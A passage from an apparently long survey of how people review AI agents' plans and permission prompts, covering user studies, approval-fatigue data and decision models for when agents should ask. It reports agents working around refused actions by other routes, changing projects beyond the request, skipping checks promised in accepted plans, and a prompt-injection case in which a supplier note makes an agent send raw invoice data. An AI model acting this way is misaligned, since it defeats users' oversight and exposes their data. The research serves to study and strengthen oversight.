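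In the lab, most participants gave every step to the agent because they were curious about what it could do or short of time. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week in their own research and kept more steps for themselves, including strategic decisions, close reading and writing arguments. One participant often kept the last step, which concerned the main innovation, explaining that nobody had done it before and "I don't trust the agent". Researchers who observe only one session with a new tool may therefore underestimate how much of the work people want to keep.

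Cocoa also rewrites the later steps of a plan when an edit makes them incoherent. Some participants wanted to keep the old steps for reference.

### Feedback on the whole plan or on part of it

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more precise editing tools lead to better plans. Its prototype, AMBIPOM, draws a plan as a graph in which each box is a subtask with an assigned agent and each arrow carries data from one subtask to the next. The baseline system let users edit boxes and arrows by hand, or write feedback that made the planner regenerate the entire plan. AMBIPOM added targeted feedback, which regenerates only the boxes the user selects, and structural edits, which merge several boxes or split one, manually or with the model's help.

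Thirteen people from an industrial research lab did four tasks on each system, starting from plans that could contain errors. The extra tools did not improve the results:

| Measure | Baseline | AMBIPOM |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Essential steps in the plan (out of 3) | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Minutes per task | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| Editing operations | 29.8 | 45.4 |
| Mental effort of editing the graph (1–7) | 4.4 | 3.9 |

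The two systems differed by only about four correct answers out of 52 tasks each, so the study does not show that the extra tools did harm. Participants liked the model-assisted merging and splitting, and five preferred it overall. It seems to have made editing feel easier without improving the plans.

Participants distrusted feedback on the whole plan, and one compared it to "rolling a dice". A separate test on 1,150 deliberately broken plans suggests that they worried too much. When the model rewrote the whole plan, at least 97% of the steps outside the faulty part stayed the same on average for every type of repair. On arithmetic problems, the repaired plans led to the right answer 84% of the time after feedback on the whole plan and 54.5% after targeted feedback, where the planner saw only the selected boxes. Targeted feedback worked somewhat better (65.7%) when the planner could also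 see the rest of the plan. An interface can therefore let people point at one part of a plan, but the planner still needs the whole plan as context.

He and colleagues also observed that participants often inspected intermediate results early in a session but later accepted plausible outputs without checking them. The sessions lasted between 70 and 171 minutes, and participants grew tired even though they were experienced users who reported a strong habit of verifying language model outputs.

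The kinds of faults that AMBIPOM helps to repair are becoming rarer. In a supplementary test with 200 questions, the old model GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and 16 more that the software could not read, while GPT-5-mini produced five faulty plans. As planners improve, reviewers will probably find fewer broken connections between steps, but they will still have to look for wrong assumptions about facts that the agent cannot see.

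### Why developers skim plans

Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have a "plan mode", in which the agent reads the code and proposes changes before making any. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about how they review these plans. Six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or simply approved them. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work later or expected to inspect the result. One had learned from repeated confirmations to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

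Skimming either the plan or the code can be sensible if the developer checks the other carefully. One developer spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. Another barely reviewed the code because they had already seen the changes in the plan. But someone may skim the plan because they expect to read the code, then skim the code because they approved the plan, and so check neither carefully.

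Some of the information developers needed to catch problems was not in the plan, so reading more of it would not always have helped. One agent proposed a dependency that could not work because it had missed a network restriction described deep in another team's wiki. Other constraints existed only "in someone's head". Developers also struggled to say which part of a plan they meant. One plan contained several numbered lists that each started again at 1, so "change step 3" could refer to any of them. An agent could still depart from a plan after it was accepted. One developer had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave them out of the code.

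### How Waypoint lays out a plan

Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code, to deal with these problems. It makes the agent write its plan as a structured file, stored with the project, that contains:

- **Scope.** The plan states the expected result and what it leaves out. It also lists the code, documents and outside systems that the agent inspected, and those it could not reach.
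- **Assumptions.** Each one carries a label for its support: evidence in the code, a claim from a named outside source, a check that the agent plans to run, or nothing beyond the agent's assertion.
- **Decisions.** For new or unconventional choices, the agent gives its reasons and the alternatives it rejected. It can flag a choice that departs from the request or affects security.
- **Acceptance criteria.** Each stage of the work ends with yes-or-no conditions. The agent has to name the command or test that will settle a condition and the result it expects, or mark the condition as one that a person must judge.
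- **Technical detail.** File edits and commands sit in collapsed blocks that the developer can open.

For example, a plan for a trash folder might assume that the search function can hide deleted items. If the agent has found this in the code, it names the file and the relevant part, which the developer can open with one click. If it hasn't, it must link the assumption to a planned check or explain what would go wrong if the assumption were false. Before presenting the plan, the agent rereads its draft for unstated assumptions.

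The developer can comment on any passage, edit the text, reject an assumption or decision, and add or remove acceptance criteria. The "Send back" button combines all of this into one request. Waypoint then locks the old version with its comments, and the agent writes a new version that keeps the same labels for the same items. This lets the developer see what became of each comment. The "Accept plan" button locks the final version and starts the work.

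Waypoint treats every assumption as accepted unless the developer rejects it. Felder and colleagues chose this default to spare people a long series of confirmations, which could have brought back the rubber-stamping they wanted to prevent. But the verdicts alone don't show whether the developer examined an accepted assumption or scrolled past it.

### What changed in the reviews

Sixteen developers, most with five years' experience or less, each planned two new features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager none of them knew. One feature was a trash folder for restoring deleted bookmarks, and the other let users arrange bookmarks by hand within a list. Each developer planned one feature with Waypoint and the other with an agent's ordinary plan mode, in varying order. Half worked with Claude Code and half with Codex. They revised each plan until they believed the agent could carry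 it out reliably without them.

Getting from the first draft to acceptance took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes without it (p = 0.001), including the time the agent spent on revisions. Developers started 21 revision rounds in each condition, but the content of their requests differed.

| Subject of the request | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, acceptance criteria or evidence | 20 | 6 |
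| Clarification | 17 | 11 |
| What the software should do | 15 | 7 |
| More detail | 8 | 3 |
| Endorsement of a proposal | 8 | 0 |
| How the plan is presented | 7 | 12 |
| How to build the software | 6 | 7 |
| Steering the agent or the session | 2 | 8 |
| **Total** | **83** | **54** |

Reviews took 2.2 times as long with Waypoint, so some increase in requests is unsurprising. Corrections to what the software should do rose by about the same factor. Requests for tests and evidence more than tripled, probably because the layout shows developers the acceptance criteria and makes it easy to add one. Developers also spent less effort on making the plan readable. Still, they made no requests or comments in seven of the 32 sessions.

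### Whether the agent kept to the accepted plan

A better plan is of little use if the agent departs from it. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 coding-agent runs, which found that suitable plans helped agents fix problems, poor plans did worse than no plan, and agents often deviated from their plans. To see what happened to their own participants' requests, Felder and colleagues had agents implement all 32 accepted plans without further human help.

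Every implementation passed all the researchers' tests for the two features, as did 16 further implementations that agents wrote without a plan. These tests therefore can't show any benefit from planning, let alone from Waypoint. They also did not cover the visible interface, so one implementation from an ordinary plan passed them all even though the agent had stopped after the server code and left out the planned web and mobile changes.

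The researchers then tracked 51 commitments, meaning participants' requests that were included in an accepted plan and could be checked in the finished work. Agents fulfilled 31 of the 33 commitments in Waypoint plans (94%) and 11 of the 18 in ordinary plans (61%). For example, one developer had asked for a 30-day limit on the trash folder and a display of the days remaining, and the agent built both. Another, using the ordinary plan mode, had asked the agent to compare the final result with every requirement. The plan included this comparison, but the agent never did it.

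The difference is large, but better reviewing may not be the cause. Six of the seven broken commitments in ordinary plans concerned tests, final checks or delivery in small increments. Waypoint specifically instructs the agent to work through the acceptance criteria during implementation and record evidence for each. Those instructions might have helped just as much with plans that nobody reviewed. The two sets of commitments also differ in size and content, and Felder and colleagues present the counts as descriptive.

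Waypoint's implementations contained more new test cases (7.6 against 3.3 on average), but they took longer (21.7 minutes against 15.0) and cost more (US$4.15 against US$3.29). For a small bug fix, the added time and cost, along with the ten extra minutes of review, may not be worth it. One participant said they would use Waypoint for a new feature but the faster ordinary mode for a small fix.

### Feeling in control and knowing what one approves

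The developers felt more in control with Waypoint (4.13 against 3.25 on a five-point scale) and more willing to let the agent carry out the plan by itself (3.88 against 3.38). When asked to compare the two directly, 15 of the 16 said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do. But their quiz scores after each session did not differ significantly, and neither did their separate ratings of how well they understood each plan.

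The quiz is weak evidence that understanding stayed the same, because it had only three questions and two were about the existing code rather than the plan. Felder and colleagues argue that someone who approves a plan doesn't need to understand the entire codebase, as long as they can judge the plan's scope, assumptions and evidence. This is reasonable, but the researchers planted no false assumptions in the plans, so they couldn't measure how often developers caught them or show whether the developers' greater readiness to authorise was justified. Agents kept to Waypoint plans more closely, but this can't explain the developers' readiness because they never saw the implementations.

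In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 participants work with a simulated assistant on six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and booking a flight. Three of the assistant's plans were sound and three had known flaws. Some participants could edit the plans, and all participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

On average, 87% of the participants who could not edit the plans trusted the flawed ones, and the same share trusted the sound ones. Some of the trust in flawed plans was less misplaced than it looks, because a flawed plan can still succeed. The plan for paying a credit card bill, for example, led to the right result 78% of the time when the assistant ran without supervision. The currency plan, however, never worked unless someone changed it, because it put two transactions into a single step and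 the assistant could perform only one action per step. At least 80% of the participants who could not edit it still trusted it.

Editing helped little. Participants who could edit the currency plan got the right result only 10% to 13% of the time. Editing also made the three sound plans worse. Each started with the top quality score of 5, and their averages fell to between 4.3 and 4.8. In the alarm task, correct results fell from 95% to 75% when participants edited the plan and the assistant then ran by itself. People given an editor in a study about editing may feel that they ought to change something.

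These participants were crowdworkers who earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan, and the assistant ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now very old. Professional developers with their own projects at stake would probably do better. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, but this makes their plans look plausible throughout, and plausible plans misled the participants in this study.

Across these studies, people were better at adding information than at finding faults. Magentic-UI's users added their preferences, and Waypoint's users specified how long deleted bookmarks should be kept, both of which only the user can decide. Asking for such decisions is a good use of plan review, but a review that relies on people to notice errors in a convincing plan needs evidence that users can do this.

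Approval rates from real use don't show whether reviewers can tell good plans from bad ones. According to *Loop Engineering* (2026), the coding agent HULA works inside an industrial issue tracker, where teams record and assign tasks. Engineers must approve its plan, which lists the files to change, before it writes any code. Felder and colleagues report that engineers approved 82% of the plans that HULA successfully generated. *AppLooper* (2026) adds that engineers found planning and coding less effortful on some simple tasks but still had concerns about quality. The approval rate would be 82% if that share of the plans were good and engineers judged every plan correctly, but also if they approved good and bad plans at the same 82% rate. To find out which happened, a company would have to check a sample of approved and rejected plans and record how many of each were sound.

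## Approving single actions

An accepted plan still leaves details open, such as which files an agent will delete or exactly what it will put in an email. A permission prompt deals with these details one at a time, by stopping the agent until the person allows or refuses a single action. For example, an agent that is tidying a team's shared drive may ask to run a script called "cleanup.sh". The simplest prompt would show the script's name above two buttons. A more useful one would have these parts:

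| Part of the prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Run cleanup.sh, which deletes 214 files |
| Target | The folder "Photos 2019" on the shared drive |
| Consequence | Eleven colleagues also lose these photos |
| Reversibility | The drive keeps deleted files for 30 days |
| Duration | Permission covers this run only |
| Answers | Allow, refuse, or choose a different folder |

### What the person needs to see

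A command's name can reveal very little about its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, counted 31 in which the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files. For example, anyone who approves a routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py" authorises any code in the script.

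Sometimes even a full description of an action is not enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in one supplier's note (a prompt injection) cause the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so a person who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

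To find out what would help, the researchers asked 80 volunteers to each review 12 requests using one of four prompt designs. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. The first design gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but combined the relevant ones into a statement of the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

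| Prompt design | Catch rate | False refusals | Median time per decision | Workload (NASA-TLX) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Instructions and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Stated consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further. After adjustment, it did 7.9 percentage points better than the full log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either design.

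The better prompts also took about twice as long to answer as the short description. Someone who receives 100 prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes on them instead of 27, so this much detail is practical only for a small number of actions. The consequence statement also has to be correct. Hossain and colleagues took it from an independent record of the agent's tool calls, because an agent that has followed injected instructions may describe its own work misleadingly. They did not test whether people would notice a wrong statement. They also recommend that the software check again if any detail of the action changes after approval.

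People who answer these prompts care about whether they can undo an action. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. One interviewee relied on backups and version control to recover from an agent's mistakes. A prompt may present an action as a "write" whether it deletes a file that the user can restore in seconds or permanently changes a system setting. The researchers suggest that prompts show whether and how the user can undo the action, with stronger warnings when they can't. The proposal is sensible, but they did not test it.

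### How long permission lasts

A person's answer can apply to one action, to the rest of a session, or until they withdraw it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found that the duration and even the meaning of an answer could be unclear:

- The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval" for each permission. With "Needs approval" selected, it still created an email draft without asking, apparently because an automated reviewer had allowed it. Users could not switch this off without blocking the tool entirely.
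- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, offered no way to withdraw access to a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions kept it if the user returned to them.
- ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that its permission settings covered, and the researchers found no way to approve any in advance.
- In ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions at all.

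These products change quickly, so some details may be out of date. Withdrawing permission is also a problem beyond these products, since only six of the 21 proposed systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it.

Lasting permissions can also be much broader than they look. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules such as "allow everything that starts with python". Such a Python rule is nearly as broad as allowing any command, because a Python program can do almost anything that the user can.

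People seem less willing to grant lasting permission before they have answered many prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. One group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They had seen only eight example actions, whereas many Claude Code users have probably written their rules after hundreds of interruptions. This explanation is only a guess, because the study participants and Claude Code users also differ in other ways.

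A lasting permission also does not specify what the user wants done with it. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, but the agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed but the practitioner had not requested.

### Why two buttons are often too few

Magentic-UI's approval prompt lets the user approve or disapprove an action. Four of the 12 people in its user study asked for a third option. A user may agree with an action but not with one of its details, for example if the agent is about to order the right pizza in the wrong size. Refusing the action shows the agent that something is wrong, but not what.

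Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for building AI applications, offers developers two kinds of approval that differ on this point. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* explains them using an assistant that books time off for employees. Suppose an employee asks for three days off but accidentally gives a Sunday as the start date.

With "user confirmation", the employee sees the request and the buttons "Confirm" and "Reject". If they notice the mistake, they have to reject the request and explain the correction. If they confirm, the agent makes the booking.

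With "return of control", the agent prepares the request and passes the details to the application. The application can show them in a form, where the employee changes Sunday to Monday and submits it. The application, not the agent, then makes the booking. This takes more work to build because the developer has to create the form and write the code that carries out the action.

Editing can also introduce errors. The agent may have checked that three days fit within the employee's balance of five, but the employee can then change the three to 100, so the application has to check the final version. Return of control sends the details to the developer's software, as the title of AWS's technical documentation, *Return control to the agent developer*, indicates. The user may therefore get no control, and can change the details only if the developer has provided a way to do so.

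In *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function*, AWS also recommends confirmation as a defence against prompt injection. This can work when the injected action looks wrong, such as a payment to a stranger. In the invoice example, a yes-or-no question or an editable form would have helped only if it also showed where the contents of the attachment came from.

Refusals can be ambiguous too. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals during a debugging session, Codex stopped asking and continued by another route. The practitioner could not tell whether it was still respecting the boundary: "It worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do". Users often want the agent to find another route, for instance one that finishes the task without opening a confidential file. The researchers therefore suggest separate options for refusing one action ("don't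 read my password file") and ruling out an approach ("don't do anything that needs my password").

Handling all these cases requires at least four answers: allow, allow with a change, refuse this action, and refuse this whole approach. Four buttons on every prompt would slow people down, but a text box next to "Refuse" could cover most of the less common cases, as long as the software enforces what the person writes and doesn't just pass it to the agent as advice.

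### Which actions people want to approve

In the Magentic-UI study, six of the 12 participants thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart because they saw little risk in it. Four wanted to approve payments, one mentioned sending emails, and one mentioned subscribing to things. These counts come from interviews and from comments people made as they worked, so participants who didn't mention an action may still want to approve it. Two participants thought the number of prompts was about right, and two preferred more prompts than necessary to avoid missing an important decision.

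The objection to cart prompts makes sense because a user can easily remove an item and can still catch the mistake at the payment prompt. But the payment prompt then has to list the items in the cart. If it shows only the total, dropping the cart prompt also takes away the user's best chance to notice the wrong item.

The software practitioners in the survey by Salerno and colleagues drew similar lines. The 107 people who answered the questions about permissions chose from a list of statements:

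| Type of request or situation | Response | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| Work in an isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| Clearly limited access | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| An action that doesn't fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
| Sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
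| Email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9% |
| Administrator ("root") access | Would never grant | 56.1% |
| Deletion | Would never grant | 23.4% |

Nearly everyone was more comfortable with read-only access, but most would never let an agent see sensitive data, which it can expose just by reading. An action's target therefore matters as much as its type, and a rule that allows all reading and blocks all writing would miss one of these people's main concerns.

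### How prompts become routine

In the same survey, 47.7% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. Some look at only one part, such as the file name (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). Most said they pay more attention when a request would let the agent write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6%), or when the request is unexpected (63.6%).

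A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but found the requests were all similar, and said "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that clicking every 10 seconds defeated the point of working faster. Deadlines also make people less careful, and one interviewee admitted to approving requests without much thought when rushing to deliver.

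The true figures are probably worse, because people tend to overstate their diligence. Some respondents may have done so, since 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. The respondents were also volunteers whom the researchers reached through professional contacts and social media, so they may care more about the subject than most users.

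Approval fatigue can lead people to switch prompts off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 incident reports involved automatic approval, which some users turn on because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. A safer way to avoid prompts is a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can do little damage. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as high-maintenance, since each new capability needs its own configuration.

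Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. Some permission systems learn from a user's past answers. If a user clicks "Allow" 50 times out of fatigue, such a system could treat those clicks as a considered decision to allow that kind of action in future.

Simply showing fewer prompts may not make people more careful, however. In Yan's experiment, the agent attempted seven actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had set standing rules received 10.9 prompts on average, while people who approved every action received 18. Yet the rate at which the standing-rules group blocked the overreaching actions was 20.1 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). People in that group had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation after so few prompts. Participants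 may have asked themselves whether an action seemed acceptable, when they should have asked whether it was part of the task.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans it presents. It interpreted the high approval rate as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex, but acknowledged that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

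Like the 82% approval rate for HULA's plans, the 97% rate alone is very weak evidence of how much attention users pay. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 prompts request dangerous actions and that users refuse 30 prompts, which gives an approval rate of 97%. Those 30 could include all ten dangerous actions, in which case users wrongly refused only 20 of the 990 harmless ones (2%), or they could include none of the ten.

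Changes in the rate are just as hard to interpret. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier approval rate of 93% from Anthropic. Refusals could have fallen from 7% to 3% because people became less careful, because newer models proposed fewer bad commands, or because the most cautious users switched to another mode.

The comparison with plans is also flawed, because people may reject a plan just because they want to refine it, as users of Magentic-UI and Waypoint often did. A 39% rejection rate therefore doesn't mean that people found errors in 39% of plans.

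A plan also gives people more to object to. Suppose each plan contained 16 separate choices and users objected to each one with the same 3% probability, independently of the others. The share of plans they rejected would be

$$1 - 0.97^{16} \approx 0.39$$

People could thus produce both of Anthropic's figures while paying the same attention to each choice in a plan as to each prompt. The number 16 was chosen to fit these figures and real plans vary, but the calculation shows that the gap between 3% and 39% isn't good evidence of a difference in care. To measure care, researchers need to use actions they already know to be dangerous.

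### The test with 1,053 paid testers

Anthropic ran such a test before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. In auto mode, an automated reviewer checks each action and blocks those it considers risky. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic then ran the automated reviewer on the same commands.

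The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated reviewer stopped 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer stopped 800 commands that the person approved, and that the person stopped six that the reviewer allowed. The rest of the overlap follows by subtraction:

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer stopped it** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
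| **Reviewer allowed it** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed permission from both the person and the automated reviewer, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the reviewer would have stopped alone, and the person would have had to answer a prompt for every action the reviewer allowed.

People were also worse at catching the commands that the reviewer missed, stopping 6 of those 116 (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it caught (15%). If their mistakes had been independent of the reviewer's, people would have stopped about 16 of the 116. Some commands may have looked harmless to both. A second reviewer is most useful when it notices what the first one misses, which these testers rarely did.

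People also caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, stopping about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue also can't fully explain the low catch rates, because people missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

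With a sample this large, chance could shift the overall human catch rate by only about two percentage points either way. The greater uncertainty is whether the testers behaved like real users. They were working on unfamiliar projects, so they had less idea of which commands were normal, and they had no files of their own to lose. Developers protecting their own work might do considerably better. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

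Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the reviewer or the testers would have refused in this test, or how many different commands the testers saw. If they saw only a few, the reviewer's 89% could depend heavily on which ones the researchers picked. Anthropic makes the product and had an interest in the result, although a gap of 75 percentage points is too large for small design choices to explain.

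Participants in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues did much better, catching 45% of violations even with the shortest prompt. They had nothing to do except review requests, made only 12 decisions, and met a violation in half of them. Anthropic's testers were doing coding work and met one dangerous command in a whole session. The tasks and requests differed, so the gap has no single cause, but it fits the older finding that people are poor at watching for rare events. Neither experiment tested detailed prompts when danger was rare, the combination that matters most for real products.

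Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but it is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more minor incidents in auto mode, the share of serious ones would be lower even if auto mode were no safer.

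On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems (those that customers depend on).

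## Choosing which actions need a person

People have limited attention for permission prompts, so designers have to choose which actions are worth one. The choice depends partly on how likely and how bad each possible outcome would be, and researchers had worked out the basic calculation long before language models could take actions.

### Acting, asking or waiting

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) studied when software should ask before acting, using LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that worked inside the email software Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated how likely they were to want to schedule something, for example because a colleague had suggested lunch on Thursday. It could then fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

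Horvitz gives each possible outcome a utility between 0 and 1. If q is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected utility of acting is

$$EU(\text{act}) = q\,u(\text{act, wanted}) + (1-q)\,u(\text{act, unwanted})$$

The same formula applies to asking and to doing nothing, and the system picks the option with the highest result. Suppose the utilities are as follows (the numbers are invented):

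| | User wants the action | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Doing nothing is then best when q is below 29%, asking when it is between 29% and 89%, and acting when it is above 89%. In the middle range, asking takes a little time but avoids both unwanted and missed appointments.

These thresholds depend on what the user is doing. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted question may be worth 0.6 instead of 0.8, and asking is then best only between 44% and 86%. Horvitz also notes that a user in a hurry loses more when the system fails to help, which lowers the threshold for acting.

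LookOut made its mistakes less disruptive in other ways. It waited longer before offering help with long messages, because users took longer to read them. If the user ignored its question, it withdrew. If it couldn't work out which day a message meant, it showed the whole week and let the user choose.

### When a prompt is worth its cost

An agent in the middle of a task rarely helps by doing nothing, because the user has already asked for the result. It mainly has to choose between acting at once and asking first, so a simpler rule is enough. Let p be the probability that an action is unwanted, L the loss if an unwanted action goes ahead, c the loss from asking, and d the probability that the reviewer catches an unwanted action.

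If the agent acts at once, the expected loss is pL. If it asks, the user pays c and still misses a share 1 − d of the unwanted actions. Asking is therefore better when

$$c + (1-d)\,pL < pL, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad d \times p \times L > c$$

For example, an agent may be about to make a non-refundable $200 booking, and answering a prompt may take $0.50 of the user's time. If the user would catch every mistake, the agent should ask when the booking has more than a 0.25% chance of being wrong. If the user would catch 13.6% of mistakes, the rate for Anthropic's paid testers, the threshold rises to about 1.8%.

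The rule implies that fewer prompts are worth showing when people read them less carefully. But the actions that no longer justify a prompt are still risky, so a low catch rate is also a reason to look for another safeguard.

The rule leaves out false refusals, which make asking less worthwhile. L also has to include losses to other people, such as colleagues whose shared files the agent deletes. Otherwise the agent will ask too rarely.

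Each prompt can also make people less attentive to later ones. In Anthropic's test, the catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If fatigue caused the whole difference, which the test can't establish, each prompt would reduce the catch rate for later prompts by about 0.24 percentage points. If 20 more prompts follow, each with a 5% chance of concerning an unwanted $200 action, one extra prompt now would add 0.0024 × 20 × 0.05 × $200, or about $0.48, to the expected losses. This nearly doubles the cost of asking and raises the threshold from 1.8% to 3.6%.

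### How often to stop during a long task

This rule treats each action separately, but in a long task one mistake can spoil everything after it. An agent that selects the wrong travel date, for example, may then book the wrong hotel and taxi. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for deciding when to stop such a task for a check.

They began by watching eight people supervise three existing agents on five tasks. People usually checked the final result. If it was wrong, they went back through the steps from the beginning, found the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked waiting until the end to check. One of the agents let users take control at any time, but six people said they were still unsure when to look.

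The model finds the schedule of checks that minimises the expected time to a correct result. Suppose the user has verified step i and the next check comes after step j. If $a_k$ is the probability that the agent does step k correctly, the probability that the first error occurs at step m is

$$P_m = (1-a_m)\prod_{k=i+1}^{m-1} a_k$$

When each kind of work takes the same time at every step, the expected time for the check and any repairs is

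$$t_{\text{confirm}} + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} P_m\left[(m-i)\,t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{correct}} + (j-m+1)\,t_{\text{redo}}\right]$$

Adding a check requires one more confirmation but leaves fewer steps to search and redo if something is wrong. The program works backwards from the last step, which always has a check, and finds the best place for the next check from every possible starting point. In the paper's five-step example, the agent's accuracy is 70% on the first two steps and between 85% and 90% on the others. Once the user has verified step 1, the best schedule has checks after steps 2, 3 and 5.

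Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people and a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Participants did each kind of task once with checks scheduled by the model and once with a single check at the end. The model's schedule cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds (13.5%), and 39 of the 48 people preferred it. Each check was 38% quicker on average, because people had fewer steps to think about.

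Nearly all the benefit came from finding errors early. When the agent made its mistake near the start, the extra checks cut the time by about 29%. They cut it by about 2% when the mistake came in the middle, and increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

The experiment probably overstates the benefit. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, whereas the paper's accuracy figures imply that the agent would complete about a third of such tasks without one. Extra checks on correct work only add time. Participants also compared the model's schedule only with a check at the end, so a simple check halfway might have worked just as well. The agent's own work took up 78% of the measured time, so a user who does something else while the agent works would save less of their own time, and the agent might sit idle at a check until they came back.

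The model also assumes that people notice every error when they check, but in the first study they failed to identify an error in five of the 40 trials. As agents improve, fewer checks will save more time than they take. At 91% accuracy per step, the figure that Zhou and colleagues used for image editing, an agent completes only 32% of 12-step tasks without an error. At 99% accuracy, it would complete 89%.

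The model measures only time, so it doesn't reflect how much more serious it is to email the wrong person than to put the wrong brand of flour in a shopping cart. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money and risk to the model, and requiring checks before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is.

### Fixed tiers in Operator

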